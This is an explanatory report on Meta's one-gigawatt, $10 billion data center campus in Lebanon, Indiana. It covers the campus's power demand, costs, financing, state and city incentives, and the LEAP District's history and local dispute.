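# Meta's $10 billion, one-gigawatt data center in Lebanon, Indiana

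## What Meta is building in Lebanon

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, is building a data center campus in Lebanon, Indiana, a small city northwest of Indianapolis. The campus will house computers that store and process data, and it is designed to use up to 1 gigawatt (GW) of electricity at once. Meta expects to spend more than $10 billion on it. The site is in the LEAP District, a state-backed industrial district of over 9,000 acres. Construction began in 2026 with support from the state and the city, despite objections from consumer advocates and residents.

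### The campus and its schedule

Meta executives, Indiana Governor Mike Braun and local officials announced the details at a groundbreaking ceremony on February 11, 2026. The plan covers 1,500 acres (about 2.3 square miles) and 13 buildings. Ten of the buildings will hold computers, and the other three will be for logistics, warehousing, networking and administration, according to the Indiana Economic Development Corporation's *Gov. Braun Breaks Ground on $10B Meta Data Center Campus* (2026). WFYI's *Details on long-expected Meta data center campus unveiled* (2026) puts the total floor space at four million square feet. That is about 92 acres, so the buildings would cover at most about 6% of the land.

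The site is in the southern part of the LEAP District, along State Road 32 and west of Interstate 65. Its boundaries and its division into as many as six phases date from an earlier version of the project, which the city made public while Braun's predecessor, Eric Holcomb, was still governor. Lebanon's mayor, Matt Gentry, told the Indianapolis Business Journal at the time that Meta had committed $800 million to a first phase, and that six phases might bring the total to $4.8 billion over a decade or longer (*Meta’s planned $800M investment in Lebanon could lead to $4.8B, mayor says*). By the groundbreaking, the total had more than doubled, to $10 billion.

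It is not entirely clear what the $10 billion includes. The state's release describes it as the cost of constructing and outfitting the campus. Meta describes it as an investment in data center infrastructure "and the surrounding community," which would include some work off the campus. For that work, Construction Dive's *Award* lists $45 million for public roads and $75 million for public water infrastructure, together a little over 1% of the total.

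Rachel Peterson, Meta's vice president for data centers, said at the ceremony that the company hoped to have the first phase online by late 2027 or early 2028, according to WFYI. Some coverage applied those dates to the whole campus. Paul's *Meta begins construction of $10 billion Indiana data center*, published by Reuters, said "the new facility" should come online in that window, and Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Spend More Than $10 Billion on Indiana-Based Data Center* (2026) gave a similar account. All three reports relied on Peterson, and WFYI's narrower wording is the safer reading for a project with up to six phases. Neither Meta's announcement nor the state's release gives a date for the last phase. The state's tax agreement with Meta counts investment made over as long as 17 years, which suggests that the full campus could take much longer than the first buildings, but Peterson told Reuters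 that Meta would be "pushing a lot of capacity through construction very quickly at this site."

Two large general contractors, Mortenson of Minneapolis and Turner Construction of New York, lead the work. They have also worked together on Meta's campus near Monroe, Louisiana. Mortenson names a third firm, Faith Technologies, as a partner at Lebanon, and Turner Construction's *Turner selected as one of the contractors* (2026) doesn't rule out others.

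Little public information is available on progress since February. On August 24, 2026, Gerber (2026) reported in *Lebanon, Jeffersonville expected to receive part of $1B Meta campaign* that construction had started earlier in the year and was continuing, but did not say how many buildings were finished or give a new date for the first phase. Meta's other Indiana data center, an $800 million project in Jeffersonville, was then on track to open by the end of the year.

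### What happens inside a data center

The computers in a data center, called servers, sit in racks alongside storage devices and the networking equipment that connects them. When someone opens Instagram, the phone sends a request over the internet to a data center, where servers select photos and videos, rank them, and send them back. Training and using artificial intelligence (AI) models requires heavier computation. Training a model means running enormous amounts of text, images or other data through it and adjusting its internal numbers after each pass. Once the model is in use, every question from a user requires new calculations.

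Both kinds of AI work run mostly on specialized chips, such as Nvidia's graphics processors. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks large sites through satellite images and permits, defines an AI data center as one that contains such hardware. The Lebanon campus will probably meet that definition, though Meta says it will have the flexibility to run the company's core products as well as AI.

Nearly all the electricity the chips use becomes heat, so a data center also needs cooling equipment (at Lebanon, mainly a closed-loop system that reuses its liquid). It also needs backup power in case the grid fails. AI data centers typically keep dozens to hundreds of diesel generators on site for this, according to *AI Data Centers* (Inskeep, 2026), a presentation for the Citizens Action Coalition (CAC), an Indiana consumer and environmental group.

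### What 1 GW of capacity means

A gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts (MW). Both units measure the rate at which a site uses electricity, and "capacity" is the highest rate the site can sustain. Energy is the amount of electricity used over time, measured in megawatt-hours (MWh). A site that draws one megawatt for one hour uses one MWh. Utilities build lines and power plants to meet the highest rate, and customers' bills depend heavily on how much energy they use.

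Meta's announcement doesn't make clear whether the 1 GW covers only the power that reaches the computers or everything the site draws, including cooling. Companies report capacity both ways. Epoch AI estimates that the whole-site figure is usually 20–50% higher. If Meta's 1 GW refers to the computers, the campus could draw 1,200 to 1,500 MW from the grid at its peak. If it refers to the whole site, the computers would get roughly 670 to 830 MW.

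CAC's count probably includes more than 1 GW for Lebanon. Inskeep lists 1,947 MW for Meta's two Indiana sites together. If Lebanon accounted for only 1,000 MW of that, Jeffersonville would account for almost as much with less than a fifth of the floor space. Inskeep cautions that some of the public sources behind these totals conflict. Meta's stated 1 GW remains the best figure to use.

Even on that figure, the campus at full capacity would draw more than a third as much power as Indianapolis, the state's biggest city, whose demand Inskeep puts at 2,800 MW. Only two AI data centers on Epoch AI's list have passed 1,000 MW of computer power: SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, at 1,246 MW, and the Amazon campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, at 1,037 MW.

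To turn capacity into yearly energy, one needs a load factor, which is average use as a share of the maximum. CAC assumes 90%. A year has 8,760 hours, and CAC takes 10.8 MWh as the yearly use of an Indiana household:

1,000 MW × 0.90 × 8,760 hours = 7,884,000 MWh, or about 7.9 million MWh a year

7,884,000 MWh ÷ 10.8 MWh per household = 730,000 households

The household figure is sound. The federal Energy Information Administration's *2024 Average Monthly Bill* gives an Indiana household average of 901 kilowatt-hours a month, or 10.8 megawatt-hours a year. It also lists about 3.06 million residential customers in the state, so the campus would use as much electricity as nearly a quarter of them.

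The load factor is less certain. Epoch AI finds that average use is typically 60–80% of capacity, because some equipment is idle or down for maintenance. The table shows how much the result changes with the load factor and compares it with the 99.2 million MWh that all Indiana customers bought in 2024, according to EIA's *Indiana Electricity Profile 2024* (2025).

| Load factor | Energy per year | Equivalent Indiana households | Compared with Indiana's 2024 electricity sales |
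|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5.3 million MWh | 487,000 | 5.3% |
| 80% | 7.0 million MWh | 649,000 | 7.1% |
| 90% | 7.9 million MWh | 730,000 | 7.9% |
| 100% | 8.8 million MWh | 811,000 | 8.8% |

Much of the news coverage equated 1 GW with about 800,000 homes, a figure Reuters attributed to grid operators. As the last row shows, the campus would use roughly as much electricity as that many homes if it ran at its maximum every hour of the year, which no data center does.

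CAC's 730,000 is therefore on the high side if Meta's 1 GW covers the whole site. If the 1 GW covers only the computers, cooling and other overhead would raise total power use, and 730,000 would be well within the plausible range. All these numbers describe the finished campus. The first phase will use only part of that power, and Meta did not specify how much in its announcement.

### Who does what

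Meta owns the project and will operate the campus. Peterson told Reuters that the company was covering the full $10 billion at the outset, but declined to say how it would finance the work.

The Indiana Economic Development Corporation (IEDC), the state agency that created the LEAP District, sold Meta the site and granted the company a long exemption from state sales tax. The city of Lebanon negotiated its own agreement with Meta, and the city council approved local incentives that included property tax relief and reserved water. In return, Meta is to make yearly payments to the city as each phase is completed.

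Electricity reaches the campus through a chain of organizations, none of which is an investor-owned utility. Boone REMC, also known as Boone Power, is a customer-owned electric cooperative that runs the local lines but generates no power. The cooperative explains in *From the President and CEO*, a column for its members, that it is legally obligated to serve consumers in its designated territory. That obligation seems to leave it little room to turn away a customer like Meta.

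Boone REMC buys its electricity from Wabash Valley Power Alliance, a wholesale cooperative responsible for securing enough supply for its members. Wabash Valley says it lines up additional power sources to match the new demand from very large customers, including Meta's campus. It calls such customers "monster loads" and says a single one can double or triple the total amount of electricity a cooperative sells.

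The Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO) runs and plans the high-voltage grid in most of Indiana. When a large new customer appears, MISO studies whether existing lines can carry the extra power and which upgrades the grid would need. Wabash Valley has already been through this process for the LEAP District. It asked MISO for an expedited review because "additional load has committed," according to IBJ's *LEAP District electricity demand doubles, documents show*.

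The city-owned Lebanon Utilities will supply the campus with water. Lebanon's own supply is limited, so the city is bringing in Citizens Energy Group, the Indianapolis water utility, as an outside supplier.

### The dispute

Meta promises to pay the full cost of the campus's energy, water and wastewater service, to match all of its electricity use with clean energy, and to restore as much water to local watersheds as it consumes. Governor Braun and Mayor Gentry support the project. Braun has said such developments cannot come at the expense of residents' electric bills, and Gentry expects the campus to give Lebanon a stable tax base for decades.

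CAC is the most prominent organized critic. It has campaigned on utility costs since 1974, and in October 2024 it called for a moratorium on large data centers in Indiana. It argues that they raise other customers' bills, prolong the use of fossil fuels and receive large subsidies for few permanent jobs. Residents have also pushed back, and Gerber found that Meta's investments in Lebanon and Jeffersonville had not slowed their opposition. The two sides disagree about who will pay for the power and the new transmission lines, how clean that power will be, how much water the campus will use, and whether the public is getting enough in return for the tax breaks.

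## Why Meta wants a gigawatt of computing

Meta argues that it needs the Lebanon campus because its demand for computing will keep growing, and a very large site can serve whichever part of the business needs it most. When it announced the project, Meta called gigawatt sites "critical" to both its AI ambitions and its core business, the social media and messaging apps that earn money mainly from advertising. It also said that building at this scale allows higher bandwidth, shorter delays and better reliability.

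Meta's AI ambitions center on "personal superintelligence," its name for highly capable AI that would serve each user individually. According to Social Media Today, Peterson said in an August 2026 interview that this goal would require vast amounts of data processing. Meta published the interview itself, as opposition to its data centers grew. In October 2026, Meta released Muse Wonder, its first frontier model, or one intended to compete with the most capable models available.

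The older products depend on AI too. *Meta postQ* (Sharma and Kyal, S&P Global, 2026) credited AI with improving engagement and ad targeting in the second quarter of 2026. The "AI workloads" and "core products" in Meta's announcement overlap because Meta uses AI models to choose which ads to show.

### What training and running models need from a site

Training a large model requires thousands of chips to work together. Each chip handles part of the calculation and exchanges results with the others before the next step can begin, so the chips need very fast connections and usually sit close together. One failed server can stall the entire job. According to Converge Digest, Meta went from clusters of 4,000 graphics processors to clusters of 24,000 by 2023, and had to develop new ways to save a job's progress and recover after a failure. At one point the company emptied five neighboring data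 centers, moved their work elsewhere and dug new trenches for fiber-optic cable.

Running a finished model is easier to spread across many locations than training one. One server or a small group can usually answer a user's question without waiting for the rest of the site, and if a server fails, another can take over the request. However, the service has to be available at all hours, and long delays annoy users. Demand rises and falls with people's daily routines, whereas a training job can run at a steady rate for weeks.

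Meta has not said which kind of work the Lebanon campus will do. The campus would suit training because its ten computer buildings would give Meta a large block of adjacent space without emptying older data centers. Indiana's central location would also be reasonable for serving users in much of the United States. Meta (2026) expects its planned campus in El Paso, Texas, to speed up progress on AI models and improve the core business, but the Lebanon announcement contains no similar statement about developing models.

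Meta could also train models in the newest buildings and later use the same chips to run those models, or to rank posts and ads. That flexibility is valuable because Meta has to commit to buildings years before it knows what will run in them.

### Lebanon in Meta's capital spending

Meta's capital spending, which covers long-lived assets such as buildings and servers, rose to $34.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026 from $19.4 billion a year earlier, according to *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026). At that rate, Meta spends $10 billion about every 26 days. It will spend the money for the Lebanon campus over several years, so the campus will account for a small part of its capital spending in any one year.

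Meta has raised the bottom of its spending forecast for 2026 three times. It began the year expecting to spend $115 billion to $135 billion. In April, it raised the range to $125 billion to $145 billion, mainly because it expected higher component prices and, to a lesser extent, because of additional data center costs (Meta, 2026). It narrowed the range to $130 billion to $145 billion in July and, Gerut reported, to $135 billion to $145 billion in October. Some of the increase therefore reflects higher prices rather than more computing.

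The company has also promised to invest $600 billion in US infrastructure and jobs over three years, according to Allwork.Space (2026). Lebanon's $10 billion is less than 2% of that.

Meta's future commitments are larger still. They came to about $825 billion by the end of September 2026, the Chinese financial news site 金融界 reported in *Meta未来支出承诺增至约8250亿美元，大部分用于人工智能算力及基础设施* (2026). About $355.7 billion of that was for data center and energy facility leases that had not yet begun. Another $454.5 billion was for purchases that Meta generally cannot cancel, including cloud computing, electricity and the manufacture of devices such as smart glasses. Both amounts had nearly doubled in six months, from $182.88 billion and $237.67 billion, according to Meta's SEC filing *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026).

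These commitments show how seriously Meta takes its forecast of demand. They also show that Meta rents a great deal of computing capacity, even though it promotes the advantages of designing and operating its own data centers.

### The other gigawatt sites

Lebanon is Meta's 27th data center in the United States by Peterson's count, but few of the others are close to it in size. Bisnow's *Meta Unveils Plans For $10B Data Center Megacampus* counted it as the company's third project of a gigawatt or more, though it seems to be the fourth. In Data Centre Magazine (2026), Peterson named Prometheus, in Ohio, and Hyperion, in Richland Parish, Louisiana, as gigawatt-scale sites. Meta also announced the 1 GW El Paso campus in October 2025, four months before the groundbreaking in Lebanon.

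Hyperion is the largest of these sites, and its plans have changed the most. When construction began in 2024, Meta put the cost at $10 billion. The company later projected more than 2 GW of capacity. In July 2026 it announced an expansion to 5 GW at a cost of more than $50 billion (Lake, 2026, *Meta’s AI data center cost went from $10 billion to $50 billion*). Bisnow reported that Meta also added 1,400 acres to the original 2,250.

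Most of the rise in Hyperion's cost may reflect a bigger project. The announced cost rose about fivefold, while capacity rose to somewhat less than two and a half times the earlier projection, so the announced cost per gigawatt is about twice its original level, or slightly more. It is hard to tell how much of that increase comes from higher prices and how much from costs omitted from the first figure.

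El Paso is a cleaner comparison because its planned capacity stayed the same. Meta first said it would spend more than $1.5 billion there, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Building New Gigawatt-Sized Data Center in Texas* (2025). Five months later it raised the figure to more than $10 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Increases Investment in El Paso Data Center to $10 Billion* (2026). In July 2026 Meta and the investment firm BlackRock put the development cost at about $14 billion.

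| Site and date of figure | Planned capacity | Announced cost | Cost per GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperion, 2024 | More than 2 GW (projected later) | $10 billion | Under $5 billion |
| Hyperion, October 2025 | More than 2 GW | About $27 billion | Under about $13.5 billion |
| Hyperion, July 2026 | 5 GW | More than $50 billion | More than $10 billion |
| El Paso, October 2025 | 1 GW | More than $1.5 billion | More than $1.5 billion |
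| El Paso, March 2026 | 1 GW | More than $10 billion | More than $10 billion |
| El Paso, July 2026 | 1 GW | About $14 billion | About $14 billion |
| Lebanon, February 2026 | 1 GW | More than $10 billion | More than $10 billion |

The early figures probably covered only what Meta was ready to commit to at the time, since a gigawatt of capacity did not become nine times as expensive between October 2025 and July 2026. Lebanon's announced cost has already grown this way since the first phase and could rise again without any change in the plan.

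### What $10 billion can buy

The $14 billion for El Paso and the $27 billion for Hyperion are the most useful figures in the table, because Meta stated what they include. Both cover the buildings and the "long-lived power, cooling, and connectivity infrastructure" on the campus. Meta doesn't mention servers or their chips in either case, or say how either total divides between buildings and power equipment.

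Meta's El Paso data center closely resembles the one in Lebanon. Meta lists both at 1 GW and expects each to support more than 4,000 construction jobs at the peak and about 300 permanent ones. It still describes El Paso as an investment of "over $10 billion," although the development cost is about $14 billion. Lebanon's cost could exceed its stated $10 billion by a similar amount.

At El Paso's cost, $10 billion would pay for most of Lebanon's buildings and infrastructure, but not all:

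$10 billion ÷ $14 billion per GW = 0.71 GW, without servers

The gap could disappear if Meta measures capacity differently at the two sites. It describes El Paso's gigawatt as "compute capacity," which suggests power for the computers alone. If Lebanon's gigawatt covers everything the site draws, its computers would get roughly 670 to 830 MW. At El Paso's rate, buildings and infrastructure for that much computing would cost about $9.4 billion to $11.6 billion, so $10 billion would be a fair estimate for the campus without its servers. Local differences in land, labor and power equipment could raise or lower the figure.

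Chips change the picture completely. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors in August 2025 that a gigawatt of AI data center costs $50 billion to $60 billion, of which about $35 billion goes to Nvidia. That would leave $15 billion to $25 billion for the buildings, power, cooling and all other equipment, which is slightly above what Meta and BlackRock expect to spend on infrastructure in El Paso. On Huang's figures:

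$10 billion ÷ $50–60 billion per GW = 0.17 to 0.20 GW, with servers

Huang has an interest in telling investors that each new site will bring Nvidia a lot of revenue. Meta may also use cheaper chips for some of the work, and ordinary servers for its core products would cost less than the newest AI hardware. But Huang's estimate is more than a year old, and Meta has since reported higher component prices. Even if the true cost were half of Huang's estimate, $10 billion would equip less than half of the campus.

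The $10 billion therefore can't be the full cost of a gigawatt campus filled with AI chips. Indiana counts outfitting the site as part of the sum, which could include some servers in the early buildings. But a finished campus devoted mostly to AI would probably cost several times as much, and Meta would have to replace servers as they wore out or became obsolete. This spending also matters to the public because Indiana's sales tax exemption applies to equipment.

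### The risk of building too much

A company that builds data centers has to guess how much computing it will need several years ahead. Investors in Meta worry that it may guess too high. People might use its AI products less than it expects, or pay too little for them. Better software and chips could also let Meta do the same work with fewer servers, leaving it with buildings it paid for but didn't need.

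The worry has grown because Meta's capital spending rose 80% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, while its revenue rose 26%. Free cash flow, the cash left after paying for operations and capital projects, fell from $10.6 billion to minus $2.1 billion. Melissa Otto of S&P Global, whom Gerut quotes, found that investors still wanted to know how the spending would produce returns for shareholders. Even so, Meta's shares rose more than 5% in late trading after the company published the results.

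According to a summary by Longport, an investing platform, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors on a call in October 2025 that the company plans its infrastructure on aggressive assumptions about demand, and that demand has always exceeded them, especially in the core business. If Meta did have too much capacity for a while, he said, it could use the surplus to improve recommendations and advertising, or sell computing to other companies, which it was not yet doing.

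Some evidence supports the advertising part of this answer. On its second-quarter 2026 earnings call, Meta (2026) reported that its ad revenue was growing by more dollars than any other company's, and Zuckerberg took this as proof that the AI investments were paying off. Nine million small businesses were using at least one of its AI tools for making ads. However, this is evidence of a return on computing that Meta already had. The next several gigawatts may earn less, because each further improvement in recommendations presumably adds less revenue than the last.

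Selling spare computing seems a weaker fallback. Meta would be most likely to have a surplus if overall demand for AI was lower than expected, and then its competitors would be trying to sell theirs too. Otto expects industry capital spending on technology infrastructure to reach $790 billion in 2026 and $1.2 trillion in 2027. If demand fell short after so much construction, the price of computing would fall just when Meta wanted to sell it.

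The effect of efficiency on Meta's need for computing is harder to judge. In October 2026 Zuckerberg said he planned to make Muse, Meta's AI assistant, ten times as efficient in its use of computing within a year, according to 东方财富网's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事！Meta财报会* (2026), a Chinese report on the earnings call. If he succeeds, use of Muse would have to grow tenfold to keep the same chips busy, which is possible for a new product. Meta could also use the savings to let Muse take on longer and more complicated tasks, or put the spare chips into training. Still, the plan shows how quickly a service's computing needs can change, and the first buildings in Lebanon will take close to two years to open.

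Building the Lebanon site in phases lets Meta open the first buildings, see how much computing it needs, and slow down or stop before it has paid for the rest. That flexibility is a risk for the city and the utilities, which have to plan for a gigawatt that Meta may never use. Other customers could end up paying for idle grid equipment.

### How Meta finances its largest campuses

Meta has begun to pass part of the cost of its largest sites to outside investors. It first did so on this scale at Hyperion, through a joint venture with funds managed by Blue Owl Capital, an investment firm. In October 2025, Meta (2025) announced that the funds would own 80% of the venture and Meta would own 20%. Meta contributed land and unfinished construction, the funds put in about $7 billion in cash, and Meta received about $3 billion back. The venture develops and owns the campus, while Meta manages construction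 and rents the whole site.

Much of the money came from bonds. BlackRock bought more than $3 billion of them, Fortune (2025) reported, and the arrangement kept the full $27 billion of debt off Meta's balance sheet. The credit rating agency S&P rated the bonds A+, a strong grade that reflected Meta's backing, but they paid 6.58% a year, closer to what riskier borrowers pay.

The leases run for an initial four years, after which Meta can extend them. Investors would normally hesitate to finance a huge, specialized complex for a tenant that could leave so soon, so Meta added a residual value guarantee for the first 16 years of operations. If Meta leaves and the campus is then worth less than an agreed amount, Meta pays the venture the difference, up to a cap. Bloomberg's *Meta’s Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025) identified this guarantee as the detail that set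 off a bidding war among lenders.

Meta has published more figures for El Paso, where it set up a similar venture with BlackRock in July 2026. Outside investors again own 80%. The first lease term is four years, and four options to extend could bring the total to 20. The guarantee starts from a threshold of about $13 billion, which declines over time. If the threshold had fallen to $11 billion when Meta left, the campus was then worth $7 billion, and the conditions for payment applied, Meta would owe up to $4 billion.

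The four-year lease gives Meta less freedom than it appears to. Meta can leave and stop paying rent, but in the early years it would still bear much of the loss if nobody else wanted the campus at a good price. Meta benefits mainly through accounting and access to money. Stanciuc (2026) explained in *Meta and BlackRock form a $14bn venture* that Meta can record its use of El Paso as rent instead of capital spending. The capital spending figures alone therefore understate how much Meta is building.

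Lenders have become more cautious about these deals. Before the El Paso bonds went on sale, some investors wanted about 0.4 percentage points more than Hyperion's bonds had paid, and talks on the rate started above 7%, according to InternetUA's *Meta залучає $12 млрд на дата-центр* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Financial Times reporting. Meta also agreed to cover construction costs more than 5% over budget. Smaller companies have had a harder time. CleanSpark, which is developing a data center for Meta, had to make large concessions to bond investors, according to The Information's *Meta Data Center Deal Tests Limits of AI Debt Markets*.

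In January 2026 two advocacy groups, the Union of Concerned Scientists and the Alliance for Affordable Energy, asked regulators in Louisiana to look into the Blue Owl deal. Earthjustice, an environmental law group, represented them. The groups feared that the new ownership left electricity customers with less protection from Hyperion's costs. The regulators declined in February, Lake reported, so they made no finding on whether the groups were right.

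It is unclear whether Lebanon will get the same kind of financing. Meta's announcement doesn't mention outside investors, but Peterson's statement that the company was paying for everything "at the outset" doesn't rule out a later deal. At Hyperion and El Paso, Meta began construction itself and brought in a partner afterward. When BlackRock joined the El Paso project, Meta's land and unfinished construction there were worth about $2.3 billion.

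If Meta did the same in Lebanon, an investment fund could own most of the campus, and Meta could become a tenant with a four-year lease. People there might notice little change, since Meta would probably still manage the construction and occupy the campus. But the city, the state and Boone REMC would need to know which company their agreements bound, and whether Meta would still have to honor them if it left.

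## Why the state and the city wanted the project

Meta was the second large company to commit to the LEAP District, after the drug maker Eli Lilly. Indiana had been buying farmland there since 2022 and needed tenants to justify the expense. Lebanon wanted better-paying jobs and a source of income other than its residents' taxes.

### How the LEAP District came about

Indiana launched LEAP, short for Limitless Exploration/Advanced Pace, in mid-2022, while Holcomb was governor. The state's development agency believed Indiana was losing large projects because it had no land ready for them. In slides from that November, the agency put the loss at more than $20 billion (IEDC, 2022). Ohio, Tennessee, Texas and other states were already preparing sites, and deals that once took 18 to 24 months now took less than six. The agency responded by buying land and arranging zoning, roads and utilities before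 a company had signed anything.

The slides listed life sciences, microelectronics and farm technology as the target industries, with average wages of $95,000 or more. The agency expected several microelectronics and electric vehicle companies to make decisions in early 2023. IEDC's *LEAP Lebanon Brochure 2023* (2023) predicted that the finished district would have hundreds of companies and more than 50,000 employees. Neither document named data centers as a target industry.

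By October 2024 the IEDC had spent almost $427 million on about 5,800 acres, or more than $73,500 an acre, according to Reich, Meador and colleagues in *LEAP spending nears $1B with projected budget shielded, investigation finds*. In November 2026 the agency asked to spend another $20 million on land for a medical isotope project, according to Indianapolis Business Journal's *IEDC seeks OK to spend $20M to buy land* (2026). Oklo, a nuclear energy and medicine company, plans to acquire up to 440 acres in the district.

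The state expects to recover its money by selling the land to companies. Lilly bought 605 acres in April 2023 for about $60 million, or roughly $99,000 an acre, about a third more than the state's average purchase price. Ed DeLaney, a Democratic state representative from Indianapolis, called such profit "an accounting maneuver," arguing that a company that overpays for land will want tax breaks or other help in return. Lilly's case gives that argument some support, because the IEDC also awarded the company a $271.5 million grant, more than four times what it paid for the land.

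The state now counts more than $23 billion of investment at LEAP. Lilly's agreements total $13.5 billion, according to IBJ, and Meta's project adds at least $10 billion, so the two companies account for essentially all of it. Much of this money has been committed but not yet spent.

### What reviews of the spending found

Reich and Meador were on a team of Indiana University student journalists who spent six months working with the Indiana Capital Chronicle to add up public spending on LEAP. They counted $985.1 million by early 2025. The total included the land, about $170 million for water studies and supply, and $388.2 million for other costs, such as the Lilly grant. The IEDC refused to release its budget for the district, calling the budget "deliberative and speculative."

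Taxpayers could recover some of the total. Land makes up more than 40% of it, and the state can resell that land. The water spending also appears to include a loan of about $105 million that Citizens Energy Group has to repay. How much the state gets back from the land depends on finding buyers at good prices. In a poor early sign, the IEDC listed a house it had bought for $840,000 at $649,900, according to Indianapolis Business Journal's *For sale*. But a single house is weak evidence of what large industrial sites are worth.

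Braun, who took office in January 2025, ordered a forensic audit of the IEDC after a political newsletter reported allegations of self-dealing. The consulting firm FTI examined the years 2022 to 2024 and published its findings in October 2025. LEAP accounted for $495 million, a third of the agency's expenses in that period, according to The Republic's *IEDC forensic analysis highlights lackluster oversight and questionable spending*. The audit's figure is lower than the journalists' largely because they also counted spending by other state agencies.

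FTI's main concern about LEAP was how the IEDC chose its contractors. Pure Development, an Indianapolis real estate firm, received $77 million without competing for the work. It kept about $18 million and passed the rest to subcontractors. Across the whole agency, FTI found 30 organizations that had received IEDC money while a board member or employee had a potential conflict of interest. Only four of them had been discussed at board or committee meetings.

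FTI reported no criminal findings, and Braun declared the matter resolved. His commerce secretary, David Adams, moved all votes from small committees to the full board and made conflict-of-interest checks routine. These changes address how the agency spends money, but whether LEAP was a sound investment depends on what its tenants build and pay.

### How Meta came to the site

Mayor Gentry started talking to Meta around late 2022, within months of LEAP's launch, while the IEDC was advertising the district for factories and laboratories. The data center was therefore not simply a fallback after years of failing to attract manufacturers.

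The public learned of the project in October 2024, when David Rosenberg, then Indiana's commerce secretary, said an unnamed company was planning a $6 billion project on 1,500 acres, according to Inside INdiana Business' *Meta eying LEAP district for potential $800M investment*. Meta's name became public on November 25, when the Lebanon City Council considered the incentives. Gentry had pressed the company to let the city reveal it.

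WFYI's *Lebanon City Council approves plans to incentivize Meta to build* (2024) reported that the council approved the package unanimously that night. The package included property tax relief and created a tax-increment financing (TIF) district, where the extra property tax from new development goes into a separate fund, usually to pay for infrastructure.

The next month, the five-member State Budget Committee let the IEDC spend $60 million on land and infrastructure for Meta and Lilly. Of that, $27 million was for about 307 acres and for deposits and options on more land, and $33 million was for water, wastewater and roads. Greg Porter, a Democratic representative, tried to block the request and then abstained, according to the Indianapolis Business Journal's *State approves $60M for LEAP District development for Lilly, Meta projects*.

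The state's groundbreaking announcement doesn't give the price Meta paid for its land. But the IEDC told the committee that it expected to return about $186 million to the state after closing a land sale by the end of 2024, and Gentry had said that Meta planned to finish buying its site by then. If that was the Meta sale and $186 million was the full price, Meta paid about $124,000 an acre for 1,500 acres, well above the state's average cost. The agency didn't name the buyer, though, and Reich and colleagues found in February 2025 that the parties had still not signed any public contracts.

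Lebanon's planning commission later sent the six-phase plan to the council with a favorable recommendation, according to WRTV's *Plans for Meta data center at Lebanon LEAP District advance*. On September 8, 2025, the council agreed to close parts of two county roads that crossed the site and transfer the land to Orla, LLC, according to Citizen Portal's AI-generated meeting summary, *Council approves vacation of county roads for Project Domino data center campus* (2025). Construction of Meta's campus, code-named "Project Domino," began five months after the vote.

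In November 2024, Mayor Gentry didn't expect Indiana to offer Meta any specific incentives, but at the groundbreaking in February 2026, the Indiana Economic Development Corporation announced a sales tax exemption that could last 50 years. The exemption comes from a 2019 law that covers data centers in general, which may be why Gentry didn't count it as an incentive specific to Meta.

### The governor's case

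Braun inherited LEAP and was unenthusiastic at first. At a town hall in February 2025 he said the district "was spawned in no transparency" by people with good intentions who didn't know how they would get basic resources for it. But his office said he remained committed to the project.

A year later, at the groundbreaking, he argued that data centers would raise wages in Indiana, but that the "ratepayer — who is fatigued in many different ways" should not carry the burden of that growth, WFYI reported. In March 2026, his office said that data centers can also help lower energy costs when operators, communities and electricity providers work together (Davies, 2026, *That 1% incentive to encourage data center approvals*).

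In principle, a large new customer can lower other customers' bills by paying a share of the costs that stay about the same however much electricity the utility sells, such as maintaining existing lines. The benefit disappears if other customers have to help pay for new lines or power plants that the campus needs.

A state report by the IEDC and the Indiana Finance Authority found too little evidence to conclude that data centers raise other customers' bills, but also found that the state lacks the data to measure the effect precisely, according to The Louisville Focal's *Indiana Data Centers Draw Billions in Investment as Report Questions Taxpayer Returns* (2026).

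The wage argument is stronger for construction jobs than for permanent ones. In 2024 Meta planned to pay the first phase's full-time employees $36 an hour, or about $75,000 a year. Many Lebanon families might welcome that pay, but it is about a fifth below the average the IEDC wanted for LEAP. The campus will also have few permanent jobs for its size.

### The mayor's case

Gentry bases his argument on the city's needs. WIBC's *Meta's $5B Boost to Lebanon Promises Major Growth* reported an interview in which he said, "Lebanon is not Zionsville," referring to a wealthier town in the same county. He pointed to children who rely on free or reduced-price school lunches and families who need better-paying jobs. He acknowledged that poor communication early on had caused friction, but said people in Lebanon itself supported LEAP and much of the resistance came from surrounding rural areas.

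Money is the main attraction for the city. Gentry expected the first phase alone to bring in about $114.6 million over 15 years in property taxes and community payments, an average of $7.6 million a year, even with the tax relief. At the groundbreaking, he described the campus as a "stable, long-term tax base" that would let Lebanon invest in its future while keeping residents' taxes low. He also told WRTV that having such a large, well-funded user had allowed the city to arrange a new water supply without raising customers' rates.

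Lebanon has begun to act on the promise of lower taxes. At a council meeting on October 13, 2026, officials proposed using data center payments to significantly reduce residential property tax bills in 2027, according to the City of Lebanon. It isn't clear which payments the city would use. Meta's yearly community payments begin only when it completes a phase, and it doesn't expect to open the first phase before late 2027.

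The mayor also cited national security. In the state's announcement, he called data centers an "essential backbone for national security, innovation, and global competitiveness" and said they secure the country's "digital sovereignty." The announcement mentions no defense or government use for the Lebanon campus. Computing capacity inside the United States may well have strategic value, but the country would get much the same benefit if Meta built the campus in another state. National security is therefore a stronger reason to want data centers somewhere in the country than for Lebanon to offer tax relief to get one.

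### Why the 2025 property tax law matters

Indiana's 2025 property tax law, Senate Enrolled Act 1 (SEA 1), made the mayor's financial argument more persuasive. The law gives homeowners a credit worth 10% of their property tax bill, up to $300 a year, and limits how much local governments can collect. Cities, counties and schools therefore have to find other income or spend less.

Under those conditions, a large business is especially attractive because it adds to the tax base without adding many residents who need schools and policing. The law's limits presumably don't apply to Meta's community payments, because they come from a contract and are not a tax. The payments are $1.5 million a year for each phase and would reach $9 million a year if Meta completed all six.

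Lebanon can't count on the state for a similar sum. In 2026 the legislature created a payment from data centers to local governments, but Davies found that lawmakers had cut it sharply in the last days of the session. A data center with a $500 million annual electric bill would pay at most $350,000 a year. The law also covers only projects that win local approval after June 30, 2026, and Meta's campus was already under construction by then.

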